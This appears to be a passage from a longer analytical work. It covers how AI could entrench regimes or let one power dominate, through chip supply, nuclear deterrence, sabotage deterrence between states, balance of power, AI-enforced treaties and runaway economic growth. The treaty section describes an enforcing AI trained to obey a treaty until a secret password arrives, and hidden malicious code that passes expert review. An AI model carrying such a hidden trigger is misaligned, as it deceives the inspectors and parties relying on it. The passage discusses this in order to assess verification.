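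### Chips, electricity and the need to keep up

An economy run by AI would depend on chips, which are much harder to get than software. Anyone can download capable Chinese models, and North Korean hackers might steal better ones. But even China still lacks the best lithography machines for making advanced chips. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) judge the supply chain for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years.

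Stockpiling chips would help for a while. If a tenth of a regime's remaining chips failed every year, half the stock would be gone in less than seven years. To last longer, the regime would need its own chip industry or a reliable smuggler.

Electricity is a simpler problem, but a serious one for a poor country. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours, about a third of the roughly 25 terawatt-hours North Korea generates annually. In March 2026 Kim named electricity and coal among the economy's main bottlenecks.

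How far behind the best AI a regime could safely be would depend on what it used AI for. Ten-year-old AI might run farms perfectly well, but a model even a few months out of date might miss a software flaw that a foreign model could find. (A leading power might reduce its foreign trade for quite different reasons, in order to outgrow everyone else.)

RAND researchers argued in July 2026 that countries that lose the race to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding AI accidents and disruption. A slower country could do this only if it had prepared well, which a stagnant regime is unlikely to have done.

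The United States and China have the territory, energy and industry to come much closer to self-sufficiency than North Korea could. AI is therefore likely to add most to the immunity of regimes that are already powerful.

### If defence became permanently easier

Technology is defense-dominant when holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that if technology were still defense-dominant once people had invented nearly everything they could, weak states could hold their territory against strong ones indefinitely. Conquest would then stop replacing regimes, and whatever each group held at the start would matter enormously.

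MacAskill's main example is the settlement of other star systems. Defenders might have the advantage there, because an attacker from the nearest star would have to travel for more than four years even at close to the speed of light and could use only what it had brought, while the defenders could draw on the energy of a whole star. If the first to arrive could keep a system, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began could hold their share forever. Auctioning the systems would favour whoever was richest at the time. Later trade might change who owned some systems, but the final distribution would still depend partly on the initial allocation.

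Space settlement might begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

MacAskill also points out that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. Even so, the land walls of Constantinople, built in the early fifth century, kept out attackers for a thousand years before the Ottomans broke through them with cannon in 1453. The future might be different because inventors could run out of new ways to attack. Nobody knows whether defenders would be ahead when that happened, and Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the ultimate balance unclear.

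Assadi adds that a group might compete hard for as long as it had to, then live as it liked once it was safe. Lasting defense dominance would therefore favour regimes that had kept up with their rivals until it began. A regime that stagnated before then might have little left to defend.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

AI could also weaken a regime's deterrent. It might let an attacker find the regime's hidden missiles, shoot them down after launch, or break into the systems that carry the order to launch. In the Gulf War of 1991, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but analysts could not later confirm that they had destroyed any. An AI that combined satellite images, radio signals and drone footage might do much better.

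A regime could retaliate only if some of its warheads survived the attack. Suppose an attacker tries to destroy North Korea's 60 warheads on the ground, each attempt succeeds or fails independently, and North Korea launches every warhead that survives. The table shows the chance that at least one warhead reaches its target.

| Chance of destroying each warhead before launch | No missile defence | Missile defence that stops 90% |
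|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% | 26% |
| 99% | 45% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 6% | 0.6% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of a regime's 60 warheads, and a 90% chance of intercepting any that survived, would still run a 6% risk of losing a city. Most leaders would surely refuse to attack at those odds. But better intelligence and better missile defence multiply each other's effect, so a regime that kept the same arsenal could lose much of its protection as both improved. Doubling the arsenal to 120 warheads would raise the attacker's risk from 6% to 11%.

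In practice, the chances of stopping each warhead would be linked. A single flaw in the attacker's sensors could let a dozen warheads survive, and a successful cyberattack on the command system could stop all of them. Fearon stresses that nobody could test such an operation beforehand. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and even a superintelligent system would struggle to estimate the odds of success.

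He also lists cheap ways for the defender to respond. It can build decoys, and it can move its launchers at random, because an AI can't predict random choices it can't observe. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and rely on printed code tables. If a cyberattack still disabled the command systems, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. If foreign sensors could see through the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into a city.

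These answers are more convincing for Russia or China than for North Korea, which has no Lake Baikal and far fewer warheads to lose, although it can still use tunnels, decoys and smuggling. Fearon's argument also depends on the defender continuing to respond. It applies much less to a regime that has stopped developing its weapons or can't tell that they have become vulnerable.

Deterrence could fail because of what leaders believe, even if Fearon is right about the technology. In other chapters of the same book, the political scientist Karl Mueller warns that a leader might attack merely because they feared a rival was close to a disarming strike, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state about to lose its deterrent might feel compelled to strike first. The danger to a weak regime and its neighbours would then be greatest shortly before its weapons became useless.

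### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way for states to stop one another from gaining that kind of advantage. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

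A state would escalate in steps, first spying on a rival's project and then perhaps secretly corrupting its training runs. If the project continued, the state could openly attack the data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, with missiles. The size and heat of large data centres make them hard to hide or bury. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no people involved.

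Debate over the proposal has continued through 2026. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. They argue that a state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that the threat could still steer it away from the riskiest methods.

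Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They also accept that poor information about a rival's progress could cause a premature attack, but say any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that for deterrence to work, AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the projects became too secure for spies and hackers to penetrate, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

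RAND has published alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or hold anyone else back. This second strategy makes most sense if Fearon is right that countermeasures can work, but absorbing the first shock wouldn't be enough if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that superintelligence would overwhelm them.

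Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to stop any state from escaping the reach of the others, so no great power could become fully immune. But it would also let a slower country hold back a faster one by sabotaging its AI projects, which makes falling behind less dangerous. A stagnant regime with good hackers could benefit from this, especially if nuclear weapons discouraged retaliation. It would first have to recognise which foreign projects threatened it, which takes expertise that stagnant regimes tend to lose.

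### When a stagnant regime would be safe

A regime could probably let its farms, schools and consumer industries stagnate for a long time if it had a survivable nuclear force, its own food and energy, and firm control over what its officials and people learned about other countries. It would be safer still if the AI systems that ran its economy did not need the newest foreign chips. A large state could meet these conditions more easily than a small one.

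The regime could let its deterrent stagnate only if technology elsewhere had also stopped improving or had settled permanently in favour of defence. If there were a 1% chance each year that a rival found a reliable way to disarm it, and the regime never responded, it would have an even chance of staying protected for 69 years. Its protection could last much longer if it detected and countered each new danger in time. Foreign rivals would then still be forcing it to change in deterrence, the field that mattered most, but those changes would do nothing for its subjects.

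Dependence on one supplier would expose the regime sooner. China could put North Korea in serious difficulty by withholding oil, regardless of North Korea's missiles. A regime that needed imported chips to guard its nuclear command systems would be worse off, because an embargo could slowly weaken its defence against invasion as well as its economy.

Even a regime that had lost all three immunities might survive if nobody wanted to remove it. Assadi mentions the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, whom the sea protected until ships could reach them. Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858, and disease then killed most of the islanders who came into contact with the colony. The inhabitants of one island, North Sentinel, still live by hunting and gathering and shoot arrows at visitors. They could not stop the Indian navy if it tried to land, but India forbids anyone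 to go there.

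## Whether several entrenched great powers could coexist

Two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, George Orwell wrote in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the weapon seemed to need so much industry that only three or four countries could build one. He thought that cheap, simple weapons such as rifles generally favour ordinary people, while expensive ones such as battleships favour despots. A cheap bomb could have helped small countries and rebels defy large states. Instead, he expected two or three huge states to agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another and to threaten everyone else with it. Because none could conquer the others, he feared they would go on ruling the world between them in an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

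### Orwell's superstates

In his 1949 novel *1984*, Orwell imagined three such states, called Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia. The explanation of how they work comes from a forbidden book that the hero reads, so it isn't necessarily Orwell's forecast. Even two of the states together cannot conquer the third, and each has nearly all the raw materials it needs. They still fight constantly over the Arctic and a belt of poor countries around the equator, but they never invade one another's heartlands.

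The war uses up goods that would otherwise make people comfortable. Comfortable people would learn to think for themselves and then see that they did not need their rulers. The war also keeps party members frightened enough to hand all power to a small group, and the ban on meeting foreigners stops anyone from discovering that the enemy lives in much the same way. In an essay on Mises Daily, the economist Murray Rothbard calls this perpetual cold war the key to how the three regimes imposed totalitarian rule.

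The forbidden book also contains an argument that doesn't depend on hatred of an enemy. Rulers have always lied to their subjects, but those who could lose a war had to respect some facts, because nobody can design a working gun with false arithmetic. Once defeat is impossible, rulers can believe and teach whatever they like. Orwell adds that a permanent peace would have the same effect.

Whether a balance of this kind would last is a separate question from whether it would discipline the regimes in it. The Warring States of ancient China disciplined one another severely for more than two centuries, until Qin conquered the rest. Orwell's superstates last but don't discipline one another at all. During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could conquer the other, as Orwell had foreseen, but Soviet leaders still worried about falling behind, some of their officials still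 saw Western shops, and the Soviet regime fell in 1991. Two great powers can therefore put pressure on each other without being able to invade, at least if their people live differently and they allow some contact.

### Three powers with 40, 35 and 25 percent

A simple example shows why three rivals might leave one another alone. Country A has 40% of the world's military strength, B has 35% and C has 25%. The example assumes that the stronger side always wins, allies add their strength together, and winners can use whatever they capture. Any two countries can then destroy the third, since even the two weaker ones, B and C, together have 60% against A's 40%.

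Now suppose A invites B to help destroy C. If they share C's strength equally, A ends up with 52.5 and B with 47.5, and A can then destroy B. B could demand 16 of C's 25 points instead, which would give it 51, but that would leave A with 49 and in the same danger. Whoever expects to end up with less than half should refuse. Each pair of attackers has only one way of sharing the spoils that leaves neither at the other's mercy:

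| Attackers | Victim | Shares that leave each attacker with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, with 25 | 10 for A, 15 for B |
| A and C | B, with 35 | 10 for A, 25 for C |
| B and C | A, with 40 | 15 for B, 25 for C |

No war divides a country that precisely, and any later change would put one of the winners in danger again. C is therefore safe as long as A and B distrust each other. Stalin took the risk of dividing a country with a rival in August 1939, when he agreed with Hitler to split Poland. Germany attacked the Soviet Union 22 months later.

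The balance fails if one power grows much faster than the others. If A's strength grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 2%, A would be stronger than B and C combined by the sixth year, and AGI might make growth far more unequal than that. B and C would then have good reason to attack A while they still could, though the same reasoning would keep all three at peace if their relative strength stayed steady.

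A surprise attack could have the same result overnight. If A destroyed more than 20 of B's 35 points without losing any of its own, B and C together would no longer be as strong as A.

Promises that A could not break would also upset the balance. If A could bind itself never to attack B, B could safely accept 47.5 points and join in destroying C. Most people would expect enforceable promises to favour peace, but in this case they would remove C's only protection. (Nuclear weapons that could survive an attack would still keep C safe.)

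### How earlier balances ended

States balance when they form alliances or build up their own strength to stop one state from dominating the rest. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of the theory that states reliably do this, wrote that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

Most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe, which had also inspired it. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues therefore tested it elsewhere in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). The eight case studies appear in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The researchers counted an action as balancing only if its purpose was to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system. A king who joined the strongest empire to hurt his neighbour did not count, because he was helping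 that empire. They classed a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominated most of it, even if some peoples remained outside its control.

The table combines the two studies that deal with Rome:

| System | Strongest contender | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BC | Assyria | It dominated the region until the Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greece, fifth century BC | Persia | It failed to conquer mainland Greece |
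| Mediterranean, from about 200 BC | Rome | It came to rule every coast |
| India, about 600–232 BC | Magadha, later the Maurya empire | It united most of the subcontinent |
| China, to 221 BC | Qin | It conquered all its rivals |
| Mexico and the Andes, from 1400 | The Aztecs and the Incas | Each dominated its own region until the Spanish conquest |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | It led a hierarchy that neighbours such as Korea mostly accepted |

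In nearly all of these systems, one state came to dominate, though some of its rivals tried to stop it. In 853 BC a coalition that included Damascus and Israel fought the Assyrians at Qarqar and seems to have halted them. But the coalition fell apart, and in 841 BC a king of Israel was paying tribute to Assyria.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. A state that resists bears the losses while the others share the benefit, so each hopes that another will do the fighting. A weak neighbour may join the strongest power to get better terms or a share of the spoils, and a conqueror can encourage this by making each neighbour a separate offer. It can also be unclear which power is the most dangerous. Around 200 BC, for example, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome defeated him, and by 146 BC it controlled Greece.

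Assyria, Rome and Qin are famous because they won, so the sample may exaggerate how often one state wins. Still, Waltz claimed that his rule held everywhere, and a few clear failures are enough to refute that. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also found strong evidence against treating a balance of power as the normal condition. He thinks a weaker version of the theory might survive.

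Europe may have avoided domination partly because new powers kept arriving at its edges. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who credited Russia and the United States in particular with restoring the balance when a state in the centre grew too strong. Great powers that already covered the whole planet could not expect such a newcomer. Conquests were also hard to hold because people attached to their local identity rebelled, but a conqueror with AI police might have much less trouble with rebels.

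The historical cases are good evidence that states cooperate badly against a rising power. They are weak evidence that such a power could now conquer the others, mainly because of nuclear weapons.

### Treaties that AI could enforce

Rivals could also try to end the danger by agreement. Assadi uses an example to explain why this is difficult. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. Dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40 would suit both better than fighting, but the first country would then be stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Companies solve this commitment problem with contracts that courts enforce, but no court can force a great power to keep an agreement.

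Finnveden and colleagues suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could take the place of the court. Countries with different values would jointly design AI systems whose goal was the compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The treaty that MacAskill proposes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* would work in much the same way as an AI-enforced national constitution, which he describes in more detail:

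- The two governments agree on a text and train an AI system to understand and enforce it.
- All armed AI systems in both countries obey the treaty and consult the enforcing AI when a case is unclear.
- These systems also watch for attempts to build weapons that would not obey the treaty, and prevent them.
- Both sides store copies of the original enforcing AI in several places and reload one from time to time, to check that the version in use still has the same goals.

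The hardest part would be making sure that the other side's systems would actually uphold the treaty. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious code in software that looks harmless, used a disarmament scenario. The software had to confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without revealing secret measurements. The winning program looked sound to expert readers but could accept objects with very little nuclear material. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real warheads. Assadi uses this example to question whether adversaries could safely build "treaty bots" together, and adds that future AI systems may be no easier to read than human brains.

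Inspectors could test a system's behaviour instead of reading its code. But a government could train its AI to obey the treaty until it received a secret password, which the inspectors would have almost no chance of guessing. Finnveden and colleagues discuss the general problem of inputs that a system can recognise but its testers can't produce. They suggest placing the system under supervision whenever such an input appears, or looking inside it for signs of bad intentions.

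A regime might also refuse inspection because a rival who understood its police AI well enough to trust it might learn how to defeat it. Some cryptographic methods can prove a statement without revealing anything else. Assadi thinks these might eventually let a country prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

A simpler proposal is for each government to deposit a large sum that it loses if it cheats, as the political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues suggested for climate treaties. That might work for a fishing dispute, but no deposit would deter a regime that expected to gain control of the world by cheating.

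If AI-enforced treaties did work, the governments that wrote them would decide what the treaties protected. A treaty that only forbade attacks would spare people from great-power war, an enormous benefit, but it would also guarantee that no regime would be removed by the others. Rulers could go further and promise to help one another against their own subjects.

After the defeat of Napoleon, Austria, Prussia and Russia cooperated against revolution. At Troppau in 1820 they claimed a right to suppress revolutions in other countries. Austria overthrew a constitutional government in Naples the next year, and in 1849 a large Russian army helped the Austrian emperor defeat the Hungarians. Five years later, during the Crimean War, Austria sided with Russia's enemies. An AI-enforced pact could have prevented Austria from changing sides.

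MacAskill points out that the treaties both sides would want need not be permanent. An expiry date would let two countries avoid war for a generation without deciding who should govern either of them forever. Elected governments might well insist on an expiry date, while autocrats who feared revolt would have strong reason to leave it out.

### Competition in a direction nobody chose

Without such a treaty, rival powers would have to keep competing, which could lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. The main historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory, so hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, even though early farmers were worse fed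 and had more disease.

Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several states, or defences so strong that a community could ignore its rivals. None of them guarantees that people will choose their future, but it is hard to see how they could do so without at least one. If they can't, the probability of an evolutionary future has a lower limit:

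P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

The formula doesn't account for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. Assadi doesn't recommend any particular numbers. If each of the three factors were 50%, the lower limit would be 12.5%. If each were 20%, it would be 0.8%. Anyone who dismisses the possibility therefore has to be quite confident that at least one of the remedies will arrive.

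Competition could also change what the decision-makers want. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves, and that gradually lose any trait that doesn't help them at work. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness turned out to be useless in economic competition.

The modern world doesn't look much like this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and no rival has conquered them as a result. Assadi suspects that this freedom may be temporary, because it depends on conditions that might not last. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for any one way of organising a society to displace the others.

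Foreign rivalry could discipline an entrenched regime, but it could also push the regime to spend less on its citizens. Suppose AI does all the work in two countries of equal size, and either economy would grow by 50% a year if it reinvested all its output. The first country spends 30% of its output on its people and grows by 35%. The second spends 10% and grows by 45%. After ten years the second economy is about twice as large, and the first country may have to choose between cutting its citizens' incomes and risking its independence.

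Military competition would also do less for ordinary people than it sometimes did in the past, because rulers would no longer need their work. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, and some of what competition produces is clearly valuable. But competition can destroy generous governments as well as cruel ones. A treaty limiting competition could protect the first country's generosity, but it could also protect a regime that gave its people nothing.

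### Five ways it could turn out

Several entrenched great powers could end up in any of these situations, and could move from one to another:

| Outcome | How it could come about | Effect on entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| War | One power gains a lead, or others fear that it will | The losing regimes end, and the winner may have no rivals left |
| Merger | The powers place their forces under one authority | Pressure from other states ends, whether the new government is good or bad |
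| Collusion | Regimes promise to leave one another alone or to help against revolts | Every regime in the pact becomes safer for as long as the promises hold |
| Continued rivalry | Nobody wins, and no treaty holds | Regimes have to keep changing, but only in ways that help them compete |
| Stalemate | Each power is too well defended to attack | Conquest stops being a danger, though foreign examples and emigration may still matter |

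War might become less attractive as countries grew richer. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that prosperity increases what a conqueror could take but also makes people more satisfied with what they have, and that the second effect is stronger. His argument depends on human psychology, so it would not apply to rulers or AI systems that always wanted more.

Continued rivalry is the only outcome that preserves the military check, and it might not last. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a war that eliminated one great power, three powers would be reduced to one after about 2,000 years on average. In the past, new states replaced those that disappeared because empires eventually broke up. Empires that AI had made secure against rebellion might never break up.

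For all three to have a good chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk would have to be below one in a million, and rulers would hardly reform their countries because of so small a danger. A military balance dangerous enough to frighten regimes into changing is therefore likely to end in domination sooner or later.

A free country could still take in refugees and show other people a better way to live during a stalemate, but under collusion it might have promised to stop. Democracies could accept such terms too, if an autocratic rival offered them permanent safety from nuclear war in return. The prospects for change would then depend heavily on what each country had agreed to and on whether any of the great powers was free when the balance of power became fixed.

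Colluding regimes could also merge without announcing it. Assadi notes that the line between coordination and government is blurred, and isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, from 1781 to 1789. Three regimes that placed all their weapons and major decisions under one treaty-enforcing AI would already form a singleton, even if they kept separate capitals and flags.

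## How one power could come to dominate the world

In the earlier example of three rival powers, the balance failed once country A grew much faster than the others. A could then have attacked, but it might not have needed to. One power could come to stand above all others in four main ways:

- It could conquer its rivals, as Qin did in ancient China.
- It could gain a sudden technological lead, such as a weapon that nobody else can answer.
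- Its economy could outgrow everyone else's until the rest of the world hardly mattered.
- States could unite voluntarily under one authority, as the American states did under the constitution of 1787.

Bostrom says that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to "achieve complete world domination". The term covers only the ability to dominate, so a country could have such an advantage and never use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world. (It probably couldn't have. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in reply.)

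### The first AGI project as a government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. The project would have to decide whose instructions its AI systems obeyed, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If the AGI then quickly produced superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. The board itself would decide whether to give power back, for example by letting everyone download the models.

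The argument depends on several conditions. The project must solve the alignment problem, or the board would not control its systems. AI must improve itself very fast for long enough, and most of this must happen inside the project, with little help from outside suppliers. Other actors must also fail to stop the project in time. MacAskill and Hadshar don't know how fast or concentrated such an intelligence explosion would be, but they think the evidence doesn't rule out an extreme one.

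A private company would be the easiest project to stop, because its government could watch it and take it over by force. Nobody stands above a government's own project, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for making chips, until they received a copy of the model. An alliance that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure. Such an alliance is also the closest thing in this argument to a voluntary union, though only its members would have agreed to it. (How its members should share power is a separate question.)

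### How a small lead in output could grow

A country might also become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or building AGI long before its rivals. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country leading in AI could do this.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger stays larger by the same factor. AGI could change this because a country could use its output to make more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and these would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with the formula

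Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy that has doubled in size also grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.005, country A starts with an output of 10 and country B with 8.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's growth rate | B's growth rate | A's output divided by B's |
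|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5% | 4% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.3 | 10% | 7% | 1.5 |
| 18 | 100 | 28.6 | 50% | 14% | 3.5 |
| 19.8 | 1,000 | 38.5 | 500% | 19% | 26 |

The two countries have the same technology and follow the same rule, but A starts slightly larger and ends up far ahead of B. In year 20 the formula gives A an infinite output, which is impossible, so it can apply only before growth reaches some physical limit. Davidson notes that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He thinks doubling within weeks may be possible at the limit of technology. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the argument fails at its first step.

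### Trade, suppliers and copying

The table leaves out trade. Countries that trade use one another's inputs, so the growth rate should depend on the size of the whole trading bloc. Suppose a country C, with an output of 6, trades freely with B while A stays out. B and C start with a combined output of 14, and after ten years they have about 47, compared with A's 20. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

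The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise from AI would give the United States about 70%. (A quarter can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would make the American share 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

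A leader also depends on other countries' products. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent ASML's lithography machines before it could make more advanced chips. Suppose ending all trade cut every country's output to a third. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards, but in the formula its economy would take three times as long to reach its limit. Country A would have to wait six years instead of two if it broke off trade in year 18, but only about seven months instead of two and a half in year 19.8. Breaking off trade therefore causes a shorter delay when the economy is growing faster. The leader could also replace its suppliers gradually, or threaten to break off trade to get better terms.

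Davidson is most worried about a different objection, technological diffusion, which is the spread of a leader's technology to rivals through trade, copying, spying or reverse engineering. Rivals can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, even a published graph of its performance made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and take robots apart to learn how they work.

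Davidson expects AI-driven growth to spread well beyond the United States unless somebody prevents it. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, and most of these are in other countries. For example, American AI companies would compete to tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots could then build the next generation there. To stop this, Washington would have to forbid very profitable sales, including sales to other democracies, and accept that the country would be poorer for a while. Davidson thinks that would take unusual coordination. A small group that had seized power and ran the economy through obedient AI might manage it, as might an American-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could also lead a bloc that tried to outgrow its rivals.

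Members of a bloc might also fear being the next to fall behind. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and 14 of the 26 can outgrow the other 12. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology, such as belief in democracy, could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent half its economy from breaking away. Some blocs might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do.

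A single company would have fewer coordination problems but would have to grow much more. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI owns $1 trillion of it and has nine months before rivals catch up. It would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion in that time. Davidson at first thought this unlikely, because he expected doubling to take about a year immediately after AGI. He later judged it more plausible because he expected the company to have AI well beyond AGI by then. The company's government would still have strong reasons to intervene.

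### Energy from space, and the limits of wealth

A country's economic lead might be temporary even if its technology didn't spread to rivals during the period of fast growth. Once the leader had invented nearly everything it could, its growth would slow and the others would catch up. Davidson argues that resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, its rivals could later copy all of its machines but would have only the remaining 10% of the energy to run them.

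In that case the country's share would not have grown. It would grow if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out. A country with 60% of world output could then take more than 90% of the energy. Davidson leaves open whether space works like this. Other countries might see this coming and resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their independence.

A power could produce a very large share of the world's output without dominating other countries. Davidson deliberately leaves war out of his analysis, and North Korea's warheads already protect it from far larger economies. To dominate, the leading power would have to use its wealth to defeat nuclear deterrence, which Fearon thinks would be very difficult.

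### RAND's simulations

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled the same question for RAND without assuming that the larger economy always grows faster. He uses "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps widening by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance, unless a large shock intervenes. The term describes wealth, so a country could have it without being able to rule others.

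The model compares a leader with a follower and tracks the gaps in how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Some versions add a gap in other capital. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations decide what happens:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

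The numbers λx and λz are negative if rivals tend to catch up. The number β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves. If both λs are negative, the lead widens when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. For example, if both λs are −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, then β × ρ is 0.81 and λx × λz is 0.04, so the lead grows even though each gap would shrink by itself. If both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, then β × ρ is 0.005 and λx × λz is 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

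If better AI helps to build better AI (λx is positive), the lead always grows. A hardware shortage slows the leader down but doesn't necessarily stop its lead from growing, since it can spend its extra income on more chips and data centres.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of three months to two years and the other values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead eventually closed in only 20% to 24% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half of the runs. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of these cases, and nearly all the rest came from reinvestment in hardware. But in the runs where the gap widened and stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

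These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew values evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-improving AI, and in those runs the leader's advantage was bound to grow. A range from −0.5 to 0.3 would have cut that to three-eighths. He based the upper limit on a rough calculation that a quarter of the speed-up in AI research would remain with the leader, but nobody has measured that fraction. The model also leaves out wars, alliances and AI systems that escape control.

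Sytsma then tested how a follower could respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
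|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped a good deal. Even with self-improving AI, strong denial that began when the gap was still small prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. The follower also had less time when AI could improve itself. In his summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years to a hundredfold gap with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

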